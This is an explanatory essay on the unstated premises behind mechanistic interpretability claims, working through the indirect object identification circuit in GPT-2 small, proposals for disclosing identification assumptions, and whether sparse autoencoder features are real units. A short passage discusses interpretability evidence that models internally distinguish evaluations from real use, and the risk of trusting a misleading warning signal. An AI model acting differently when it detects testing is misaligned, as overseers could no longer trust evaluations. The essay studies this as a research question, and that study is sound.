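# Auditing the hidden assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability claims

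## What interpretability research claims about a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers divide a trained network into parts and describe what each part does. They have to work this out after training because the training process, not a programmer, sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, and developers generally do not know how the finished network does what it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares the work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the system into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test those hypotheses.

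Interpretability research usually produces an explanation in words, for instance that a network answers a certain kind of question in three steps, each carried out by a particular group of components. Experiments support the explanation, but it follows from them only if certain other statements, called premises, are also true. Papers seldom state their premises, so a reader who wants to know how far to trust a result has to identify them, which requires some vocabulary.

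### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The intermediate numbers the network computes are called activations. They change with the input, while the network's weights, which are learned during training, stay fixed.

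At each token position the network holds a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. All communication between layers passes through it.

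The layers are of two types, attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. Each head computes a weight for every token so far, and researchers say that it "attends" to the tokens with large weights. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of each type and 12 heads in every attention layer, or 144 heads in all.

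### Features and the tools for finding them

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Researchers therefore prefer to speak of features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French". A direction is a particular mixture of neurons, and the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the feature is present. A label is the short description in words that someone attaches to a feature, a neuron or a head.

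Beyond that, "feature" has no settled definition. Bereska and Gavves require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, instead treated a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number:

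*h = f₁ − f₂*

Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). If only the first is present, *h* is +1; if only the second is, *h* is −1, so the sign tells them apart. If both are present, they cancel and *h* is 0, the same as when neither is present. This works best when the features are rare, because they then seldom occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data do learn to store features this way. They were unsure how much of this applies to real language models, and the question remains in dispute.

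If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. They can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Nobody specifies the features beforehand, so they are labeled afterward, often by someone who looks at the inputs that activate each one.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. The researcher chooses the property in advance and measures the probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses that information.

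### Circuits, ablation and patching

To learn what a network uses, researchers change something inside it and measure the effect on the output. They are often looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour.

Ablation is the cruder of the two main interventions. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value from another input, then checks which of the network's behaviors degrade. Zero is the simplest choice but an arbitrary one, because later layers may depend on the component's usual activation level even when that level carries no information about the particular input.

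Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. This test misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

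### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, used these methods to explain one small skill of GPT-2 small from beginning to end. They gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It has since become a standard test case for interpretability methods.

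A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out much the same procedure in three steps.

1. **Detect the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. A second group, the induction heads, produces a similar signal by another route.
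2. **Suppress it.** At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and pass it on, which makes the heads in the next step attend less to "John".
3. **Copy the other name.** Name mover heads attend to the name that remains and raise its logit, so that "Mary" comes out ahead.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Eight are backup name movers, which normally contribute little to the answer but take over the copying when the researchers disable the regular name movers. Two others lower the correct name's score, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each stage, they looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had already found, using a form of patching that changes only the direct route from one head to a chosen later component.

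They then measured how well the circuit does on its own, using the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the intact model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. This test is easier than requiring the correct name to be the model's top prediction, because a third word can score higher than both names. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which counts right and wrong answers instead, GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its IOI prompts right.

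To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside it. They set each one to its average over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, so that grammatical information survived while information about who was repeated did not. They also kept each of the 26 heads only at the token positions where it had a role, which left 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. With *F* for the average logit difference, the gap between model and circuit was

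*|F(model) − F(circuit)| = 0.46,*

or 13% of 3.56. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the model's performance. Researchers call this quantity faithfulness: how much of the full network's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact.

### The number and the sentence

The IOI result pairs a figure of 87% with the explanation that GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object by detecting the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other one. People tend to quote the two together, as though the figure established the explanation.

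The 87% figure means that, on prompts from 15 templates, the average gap between two logits came within 13% of its usual value when the researchers held the other heads at their averages and left the MLP layers running. It doesn't measure whether the heads "detect", "suppress" or "copy" anything, and it would have been the same if the researchers had left the heads unnamed or given them the wrong names. The claim that the heads do these things requires several more premises. The original paper already contains evidence on some of them, and not all of it is favourable.

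Wang and colleagues separately checked that the name mover heads copy names. They passed the activations at a name through each head's weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good support for the label, and it is independent of the 87% figure. The labels of the duplicate token and induction heads have weaker support, because the researchers ran out of time for some of the checks they wanted to do.

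Another premise is that disabling a component reveals what it does in the undamaged network. Disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Judging importance by the size of that drop would lead to the conclusion that the name movers hardly matter, when the backup heads had compensated for their loss.

These 26 heads must also be the right set to describe. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup heads and the two heads that lower the correct name's score. The smaller circuit's gap from the full model was only 0.1, which by the same arithmetic makes it about 97% faithful, more than the larger circuit. The researchers preferred the larger one because it resembled the model more closely when they removed the same heads from both, though a deliberate search still found sets of heads whose removal left circuit and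 model as much as 3.09 apart. The claim that the 26 heads perform the task also assumes that the MLP layers are in place, since the model cannot perform it at all with every MLP layer after the first knocked out.

Finally, the sentence is about how the model identifies indirect objects, while the measurement covers 15 templates. Here the researchers ran a test that is more persuasive than measuring faithfulness. They reasoned that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. The researchers had thus used their explanation to predict a failure that played no part in constructing it. They conceded, however, that someone could have thought of such prompts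 without knowing the circuit, and that some heads behaved on them in ways their analysis did not cover.

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that activations carry some information about a feature, and the highest is that an account in terms of features correctly predicts what happens under changes it was not fitted to. The fourth is that one can swap in a simplified substitute without altering the network's behaviour. If one extends the scale to circuits, 87% faithfulness is roughly fourth-level evidence, but the three-step sentence is a sixth-level claim. The experiment with the extra "Mary" supports that sixth-level claim better than a higher faithfulness score would have.

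In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audit published papers for this gap and summarize the point as "Validation is not identification." They use the term "identification assumption" for a premise that must hold for a measured effect to count as evidence for one particular causal claim. The three-step account of IOI may well be broadly right, but the case for it rests at least as much on the copying test, the patching experiments and the successful prediction as on the figure that people remember.

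These questions matter beyond specialists because AI companies now use interpretability results as evidence about the safety of models they release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, has a section on the model's internals that includes experiments inhibiting its internal representations of being under evaluation. In February 2026, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, among other interpretability tools, to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. Concluding from this that the model registers when someone is testing it requires assuming that the internal difference tracks the testing itself rather than something that tends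 to accompany it, such as the style or subject matter of test prompts. If developers are mistaken about this assumption, they might discount good test results that they should have believed, or rely on an internal warning signal that tracks the wrong thing.

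## Writing down what a result depends on

Researchers can list the premises of a result in the paper that reports it, along with the reason for believing each one and the finding that would count against it. Readers can then tell which premises are supported by evidence and which the researchers have assumed. If later work shows that a premise is false, readers can also work out more easily which conclusions to drop.

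Lin and Liu borrow the practice from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates effects from data. Suppose an economist finds that people who took a training course earn more afterwards than people who did not. To conclude that the course raised their wages, the economist has to assume that the two groups did not already differ in some way that affects pay, such as ambition. By convention, economists state such assumptions early in a paper. They still disagree about causes, but critics can argue about a stated assumption instead of guessing at it.

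### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu looked for the same practice in interpretability research and did not find it. In their first audit, one person coded ten papers, chosen by hand to cover several methods. The IOI paper was among them. The coder answered four questions about each:

- Does the abstract make a causal claim, and does it give a basis for one?
- Does the main text state the identification assumptions?
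- Did the researchers run a test that could have shown their claim to be false?
- Do they offer a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that connect the two?

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions in passing. Eight made causal claims only by implication. The coder found a partial test of falsifiability in three papers and a full test in none. Five papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, and three partly did so. The main purpose of the other two was to criticise such scores.

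In a second audit, two coders independently rated 30 papers and again found none with a section on identification assumptions. The number of papers that used a validation score instead was 19 if the more lenient coder's rating settled disagreements and 26 if the harsher coder's did. On the lenient count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think published warnings about patching have made its users more careful.

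The coders in this second audit saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area, so they could hardly have found a section on identification assumptions even if a paper had one. The zero-out-of-ten result is better evidence because its coder also searched the main text, but it comes from only one coder and a small, hand-picked sample.

The two coders also disagreed a good deal. Lin and Liu measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

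*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper discloses its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, which implies chance agreement of about 42%. They agreed 77% of the time on whether a score stands in for assumptions, but chance agreement was about 60%, so kappa was only 0.43. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement over disclosure supports their case, because coders would easily have recognised a clear statement of assumptions. That is partly fair, but coders who have to infer a paper's contents from its abstract would disagree too.

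### Checking two of the codings

Some of the audit's descriptions of individual papers are wrong. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the IOI circuit has 26. They also write that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" the possibility that the model has parallel routes to the answer. But Wang and colleagues describe such a route, the backup name movers, and also work through an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that named only one would leave out half the mechanism.

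To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues proposed a criterion called completeness. If *C* is the circuit, *M* the model and *K* any set of heads in the circuit, then

*|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|*

should be small, where *F* is again the average logit difference. In the imaginary model, let *C* be one of the two circuits and let *K* be all of it. Removing *K* leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model carries on with its other circuit, so the gap is large. This is the test that the IOI circuit failed when the researchers searched deliberately for large gaps. Lin and Liu nevertheless coded the paper as having no test that could have counted against its claims.

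Lin and Liu's account of *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) has similar problems. They write that it studied GPT-2 and assumed each feature was indivisible and stood for a single concept. The paper actually studied a small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and reported that features split as the sparse autoencoder grows. An autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. One with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had more still.

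They also tested some of their labels in detail, on features chosen partly because they were easy to analyse. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their "Arabic script" feature was active. They took "an agnostic position" on whether features are fundamental to the network or only a convenient description. They conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would recover an idealised set of "true features". Some of their interpretation relies on that idea, but they presented it as a conjecture, which is close to the disclosure that Lin and Liu want.

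Given errors like these in two well-known papers, the audit's counts deserve little weight, but the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on them. As Lin and Liu themselves point out, anyone who makes a causal claim relies on assumptions, regardless of how many other researchers leave theirs unstated.

### The disclosure protocol

Lin and Liu propose five requirements for papers that use causal language, which they would like conferences to add to their submission checklists:

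1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
2. If it is about a cause, name the strategy for identifying it.
3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the results change if it fails, or a description of the finding that would count against it.
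5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions turned out to be false.

They also list what the usual scores don't test. In causal abstraction, one of the methods, the researcher writes down a simple step-by-step model of a task and searches the network's activations for parts that correspond to the simple model's variables. The researcher then swaps those parts between runs to see whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

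| Method | Score that researchers usually report | Assumptions the score does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The circuit covers every route to the answer, and patching does not switch on a dormant one |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | Change in behaviour when researchers turn a feature up | The autoencoder has found the network's own features, and they do not divide further |
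| Causal abstraction | How well the network matches the simple model | The match is genuine and not a product of the search |
| Probing followed by ablation | Drop in performance | The concept occupies a small part of the activations, and the ablation removes all of it |

In the last row, for example, a researcher might ablate a few neurons, see no effect, and conclude that the network does not use the concept, when the concept is actually spread over many other neurons.

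Under this protocol, Wang and colleagues would list three assumptions for IOI: that the circuit includes every route to the answer, that patching does not activate parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Their completeness test and discovery of the backup heads had already produced evidence against the first two. But a reader has to collect these results from different parts of the paper, and the abstract mentions only "remaining gaps in our understanding". A section on assumptions would have put these results next to the 87% figure.

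### Wording that is stronger than the evidence

A paper can disclose every assumption and still overstate its result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem with a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions into three rungs. The lowest rung is association, or whether A and B go together. The second is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The highest is counterfactual, or whether B would have been different in one particular case if A had been. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

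Their running example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. If the activations in some layer predict refusals, researchers can say refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, they can say the change causes refusals on the prompts they tried. They can't yet say they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the change will work on new kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

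One counterfactual question is what change could have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over most scientists here, because they can rerun the network on the same prompt with a single activation altered. But a refusal on the rerun would not show that only this activation could have made the difference, although talk of "the" mechanism suggests that it would.

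Joshi and colleagues list seven places where claims commonly go beyond the evidence:

| What the evidence shows | What the claim implies |
|---|---|
| A circuit reproduces the behaviour | No other circuit does |
| A feature and a behaviour go together | The feature causes the behaviour |
| A probe can read a concept from the activations | The model computes with the concept |
| A component matters on the tested inputs | It matters on other inputs too |
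| One direction predicts a concept best | The whole concept lies along that direction |
| A mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour | The behaviour requires that mechanism |
| A method achieves a low error | It has found the one correct circuit or set of features |

Several of these gaps arise because the evidence fits more than one explanation equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders might reproduce a network's activations equally well with different lists of features. To find out which list the network uses, researchers would need a different kind of experiment rather than a lower error.

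In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the method behind it. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method, or 47% after they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch. Papers on circuit discovery averaged 64%, compared with 35% for applied work.

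A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial coding under human oversight. When seven models classified the same claims, their agreement was moderate. The scheme puts "encodes" on the top rung even if the researchers hedged it, as in "may encode", or only meant that a probe can decode something. The figures therefore measure how strongly a reader could interpret the wording. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing them as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

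### Declaring the level of a claim

A website called Mechanistic Validity, whose pages do not name an author, offers criteria for judging claims about circuits. One of them, in Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, is that researchers should declare the level of each main claim before they collect the evidence. The three basic levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr. An implementational claim is about components: ablating these heads lowers the logit difference. An algorithmic claim names a procedure: the heads detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other. A computational claim names the problem solved: the model identifies indirect objects. (Mechanistic Validity also has a finer scale with seven levels.)

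The rule is meant to stop claims from gradually becoming stronger than their evidence. Patching gives researchers a list of heads. They call some of them "name movers", which already implies a procedure, and a few sentences later they write that the model "computes" indirect object identification. Each step needs its own evidence, even if it feels natural. If ablating a head changes the output, that shows the head matters to the task, but not that it moves names. The site suggests more cautious wording, such as "a circuit faithful to" the behaviour under a named procedure instead of "the circuit".

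The rule is hard to apply. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit rates the paper's evidence as matching the level of its claims, then later concludes that the algorithmic claim has no valid evidence. It also says performance falls by 87% when researchers ablate the circuit, but 87% is the performance that remains when they ablate everything else. The site's view that ablation can never support an algorithmic claim seems too strict. A single ablation cannot, but if a proposed algorithm correctly predicts the results of many different interventions, those results count in its favour.

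### Tracing a claim to its sources

Premises often come from other papers, which have premises of their own. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes software that links each claim to the specific claims, experiments and plots it depends on, whereas an ordinary citation points to a whole paper. A reviewer could follow these links back step by step, and if someone refuted a result, everyone relying on it would receive a warning. The software would also estimate how credible each claim is, but people would make the final judgment.

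They illustrate such an audit with an invented medical study. Researchers claim to have found the components that a model uses to flag possible heart attacks as urgent. The auditors check the data, rerun part of the experiment and get similar results, but then notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent". That probability can rise because unrelated words have become less likely, even if the model favours "urgent" over "not urgent" no more than before. When the auditors compare the logits of the two answers instead, several of the supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect. Everything else in the study was sound, but its conclusion depended on an unchecked assumption about the metric.

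The links would be part of a public platform for continuous review, where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forums and chat servers. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment by a researcher who retested the IOI circuit with a method called causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and someone who read only the published paper would not learn of them. Their main example of the need for better auditing is a disagreement between two peer-reviewed papers about how a network performs group operations, a kind of algebra. The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be of little use without an active community.

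### Objections to listing premises

Some researchers see interpretability as engineering that doesn't need causal claims. Lin and Liu reply that the protocol applies only to papers that use causal language, so anyone can avoid it by describing results more modestly. In a more developed version of this view, Neel Nanda and others would judge interpretability work by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and then fail in real use. They cite probes, built on sparse autoencoder features, that failed when the data changed. This is a good answer when people will rely on a method in new conditions, as in safety work, but a weaker one for a tool that its users can keep checking against results.

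Others think it is too early for formal standards. Lin and Liu reply that they are asking researchers only to state what their experiments already assume, without imposing any theory of causation. Lan and colleagues want the standards to be minimal and open to constant revision. But if two coders with the same instructions cannot agree on what counts as disclosing an assumption, conference reviewers will struggle too, which is a reason to test the protocol on full papers before making it compulsory.

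A harder worry to dismiss is that authors will fill the new section with boilerplate, especially as Lin and Liu supply templates to copy. They say reviewers should learn to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. Their fourth requirement, to say what would refute the claim, is probably the best safeguard, because that is hard to do without thinking about the particular claim. Lan and colleagues likewise warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

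### Seven premises

The following list combines premises from all these proposals and applies each to IOI. It also draws on *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which derives five similar principles partly from the history of neuroscience. None of the sources gives the list in this form. The choice of measurement has no separate entry because, as Hu and colleagues argue, it affects every inference. They also advise researchers to revisit earlier questions as new results come in rather than work through such a list only once.

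1. The units are real. The parts that an explanation names should be parts into which the network's computation really divides. Attention heads have an advantage over learned features because they belong to the network's design. Even so, a head may not be the best unit. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name occurred twice and a more influential one for where it first appeared.

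2. The labels are right. The copying test supports the label "name mover". "Induction head" is less secure. Heads of this kind got their name because they continue repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. In IOI the model uses their output to locate the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. Of the eight backup name movers, only four closely resemble regular name movers before the researchers disable anything, and two seem to copy the wrong name.

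3. The probe reads what the model uses. This premise does not apply to IOI, since the three-step account does not rest on a trained probe. It would apply if someone trained a classifier to find the repeated name in the activations and concluded that the model relies on that information.

4. The intervention isolates a cause. An intervention can disturb the rest of the system, or the rest can make up for it. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts their singing at once, but after permanent damage to it they recover. The backup heads create a similar difficulty in GPT-2 small. A more selective experiment gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues changed only the position information coming from the duplicate token and induction heads, and the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves.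 Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So what these heads pass on is mainly a position, which simply disabling them would not have revealed.

5. No rival explanation fits as well. Wang and colleagues' own smaller circuit was more faithful than the one they chose, and Mechanistic Validity cites later work that found other circuits with comparable scores. Those circuits might carry out the same three steps with different heads, in which case the list of heads would be in doubt but the algorithm might survive.

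6. The method finds nothing where nothing exists. Wang and colleagues compared the name movers with average heads, and the extra "Mary" with an extra "John". These are useful controls, but both use the trained model, and they did not look for a circuit in an untrained one. Bricken and colleagues did run a control of this kind. They shuffled their transformer's weights and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the others.

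7. The finding transfers. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. There too, a small number of heads act directly on the output, but not all of them attend to the two names. The three-step account may therefore need changes even for GPT-2 small's nearest relative.

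## Whether a feature is a real unit and its label is right

An explanation that mentions a "French text" feature assumes that the network computes with such a unit and that "French text" describes it correctly. Either assumption can be false while the other is true. The feature might track French perfectly while the network handles French spelling and grammar separately, in which case the label is right but the feature is not a unit the network uses. Or the unit might be real but respond to accented letters, and so fire on Portuguese as well.

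### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Neurons are the obvious candidates for units. Early interpretability researchers closely studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. They found many neurons in its early layers, such as curve detectors, that Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe as clearly corresponding to features. Other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

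Superposition offered an explanation: these neurons look muddled because features overlap in them. The features may still be recoverable if few are active at once. Bricken and colleagues compared this to compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from surprisingly few measurements when most of the signal is zero. A sparse autoencoder attempts such a recovery by rewriting a vector of activations *x* as

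*x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

*‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)*

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. *S* is a penalty that grows as more features are active, and *λ* sets its weight. The autoencoder therefore learns accurate, short descriptions of the activations. The formula doesn't measure what later layers do with those activations, so a low score doesn't show whether the network uses these directions.

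Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they appear. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise, the simplest of which needs only two neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is *f₁ + f₂* and the other's is *f₁ − f₂*. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But there are only as many features as neurons, and the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Half the sum of the two activations is exactly *f₁*.

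### Moving features between autoencoders

If autoencoders recover the network's own units, autoencoders of different sizes should recover the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not divide further).

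To compare two autoencoders, they matched each feature in the larger one with the feature in the smaller one whose direction was most similar. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and counted a feature as novel if its best match scored below 0.7. Between the autoencoders with 1,536 and 768 features, 657 of the larger one's features (43%) were novel. An earlier post on the experiments, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), gives the same count of 657 but reports the share as 35%.

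A low similarity score doesn't prove that a feature adds anything, so the researchers also inserted the larger autoencoder's features into the smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. A feature with new information should reduce the reconstruction error, while a duplicate should increase it because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice. Most features below the 0.7 line reduced the error, and inserting all 657 cut it by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the smaller autoencoder has a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller autoencoder does markedly worse on text where the feature is active. Failing to find a "make sure" feature in the smaller autoencoder therefore would not show that GPT-2 lacks one.

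The exact share depends on the cutoff. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 because insertion stopped helping at roughly that value. For autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a more recent Google model, the corresponding value was 0.4, but the finding of missing features held in both models.

Training a larger autoencoder fills gaps, but the autoencoder can then learn combinations of the network's features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn those six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use just one. Training favours the nine combinations because the penalty is lower when fewer features are active, even though the network has only six features.

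To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues took an autoencoder with 49,152 features and trained a second autoencoder on its feature directions. The second autoencoder split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. They then gave a language model the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature's own label from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are informative, but they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The "Albert Einstein" direction may therefore contain information that isn't in any of its parts.

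Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94% of features between autoencoders of equal size on GPT-2 small. The type of autoencoder probably explains part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that more features matched across seeds in autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, as the GPT-2 ones were, than in a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

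Features that disappear when the seed changes seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. Stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. Even so, groups of unstable features covered the same few dimensions from run to run, though each run divided those dimensions differently. In such cases the group is a better candidate for a real unit than any single feature in it.

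Anyone who claims that a network has an Einstein feature needs to say which autoencoder it came from. The claim is safer if the feature still appears when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed and size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That works if the autoencoder is only a tool, but it means giving up the idea of a single correct list of features.

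### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers should never have needed the autoencoders. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition.

Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. It was the only such circuit they published, and he knows of no other. He also now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's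 26,000-word post* (2026).

The rereading of the car circuit is strong because storing a feature in superposition is only useful if something later retrieves it. But removing the best-known example of superposition does not show that there are no others.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but made architectural changes of a kind that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. With these changes, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. These broader neurons did not combine unrelated things, which one might expect them to do if superposition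 were a response to lack of space.

This is good evidence that a vision network of that size can do without polysemantic neurons. It is weaker evidence about whether the original network used superposition, because the modified network is a different one. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and reports that its least legible neurons had grown into neighbouring concepts.

Even a network with many readable neurons can apparently contain features that no single neuron reveals. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to the network's early layers, where single neurons had been easiest to read. The autoencoders uncovered additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

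Most of the interest now lies in language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their small transformer on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into a neuron's weaker activations.

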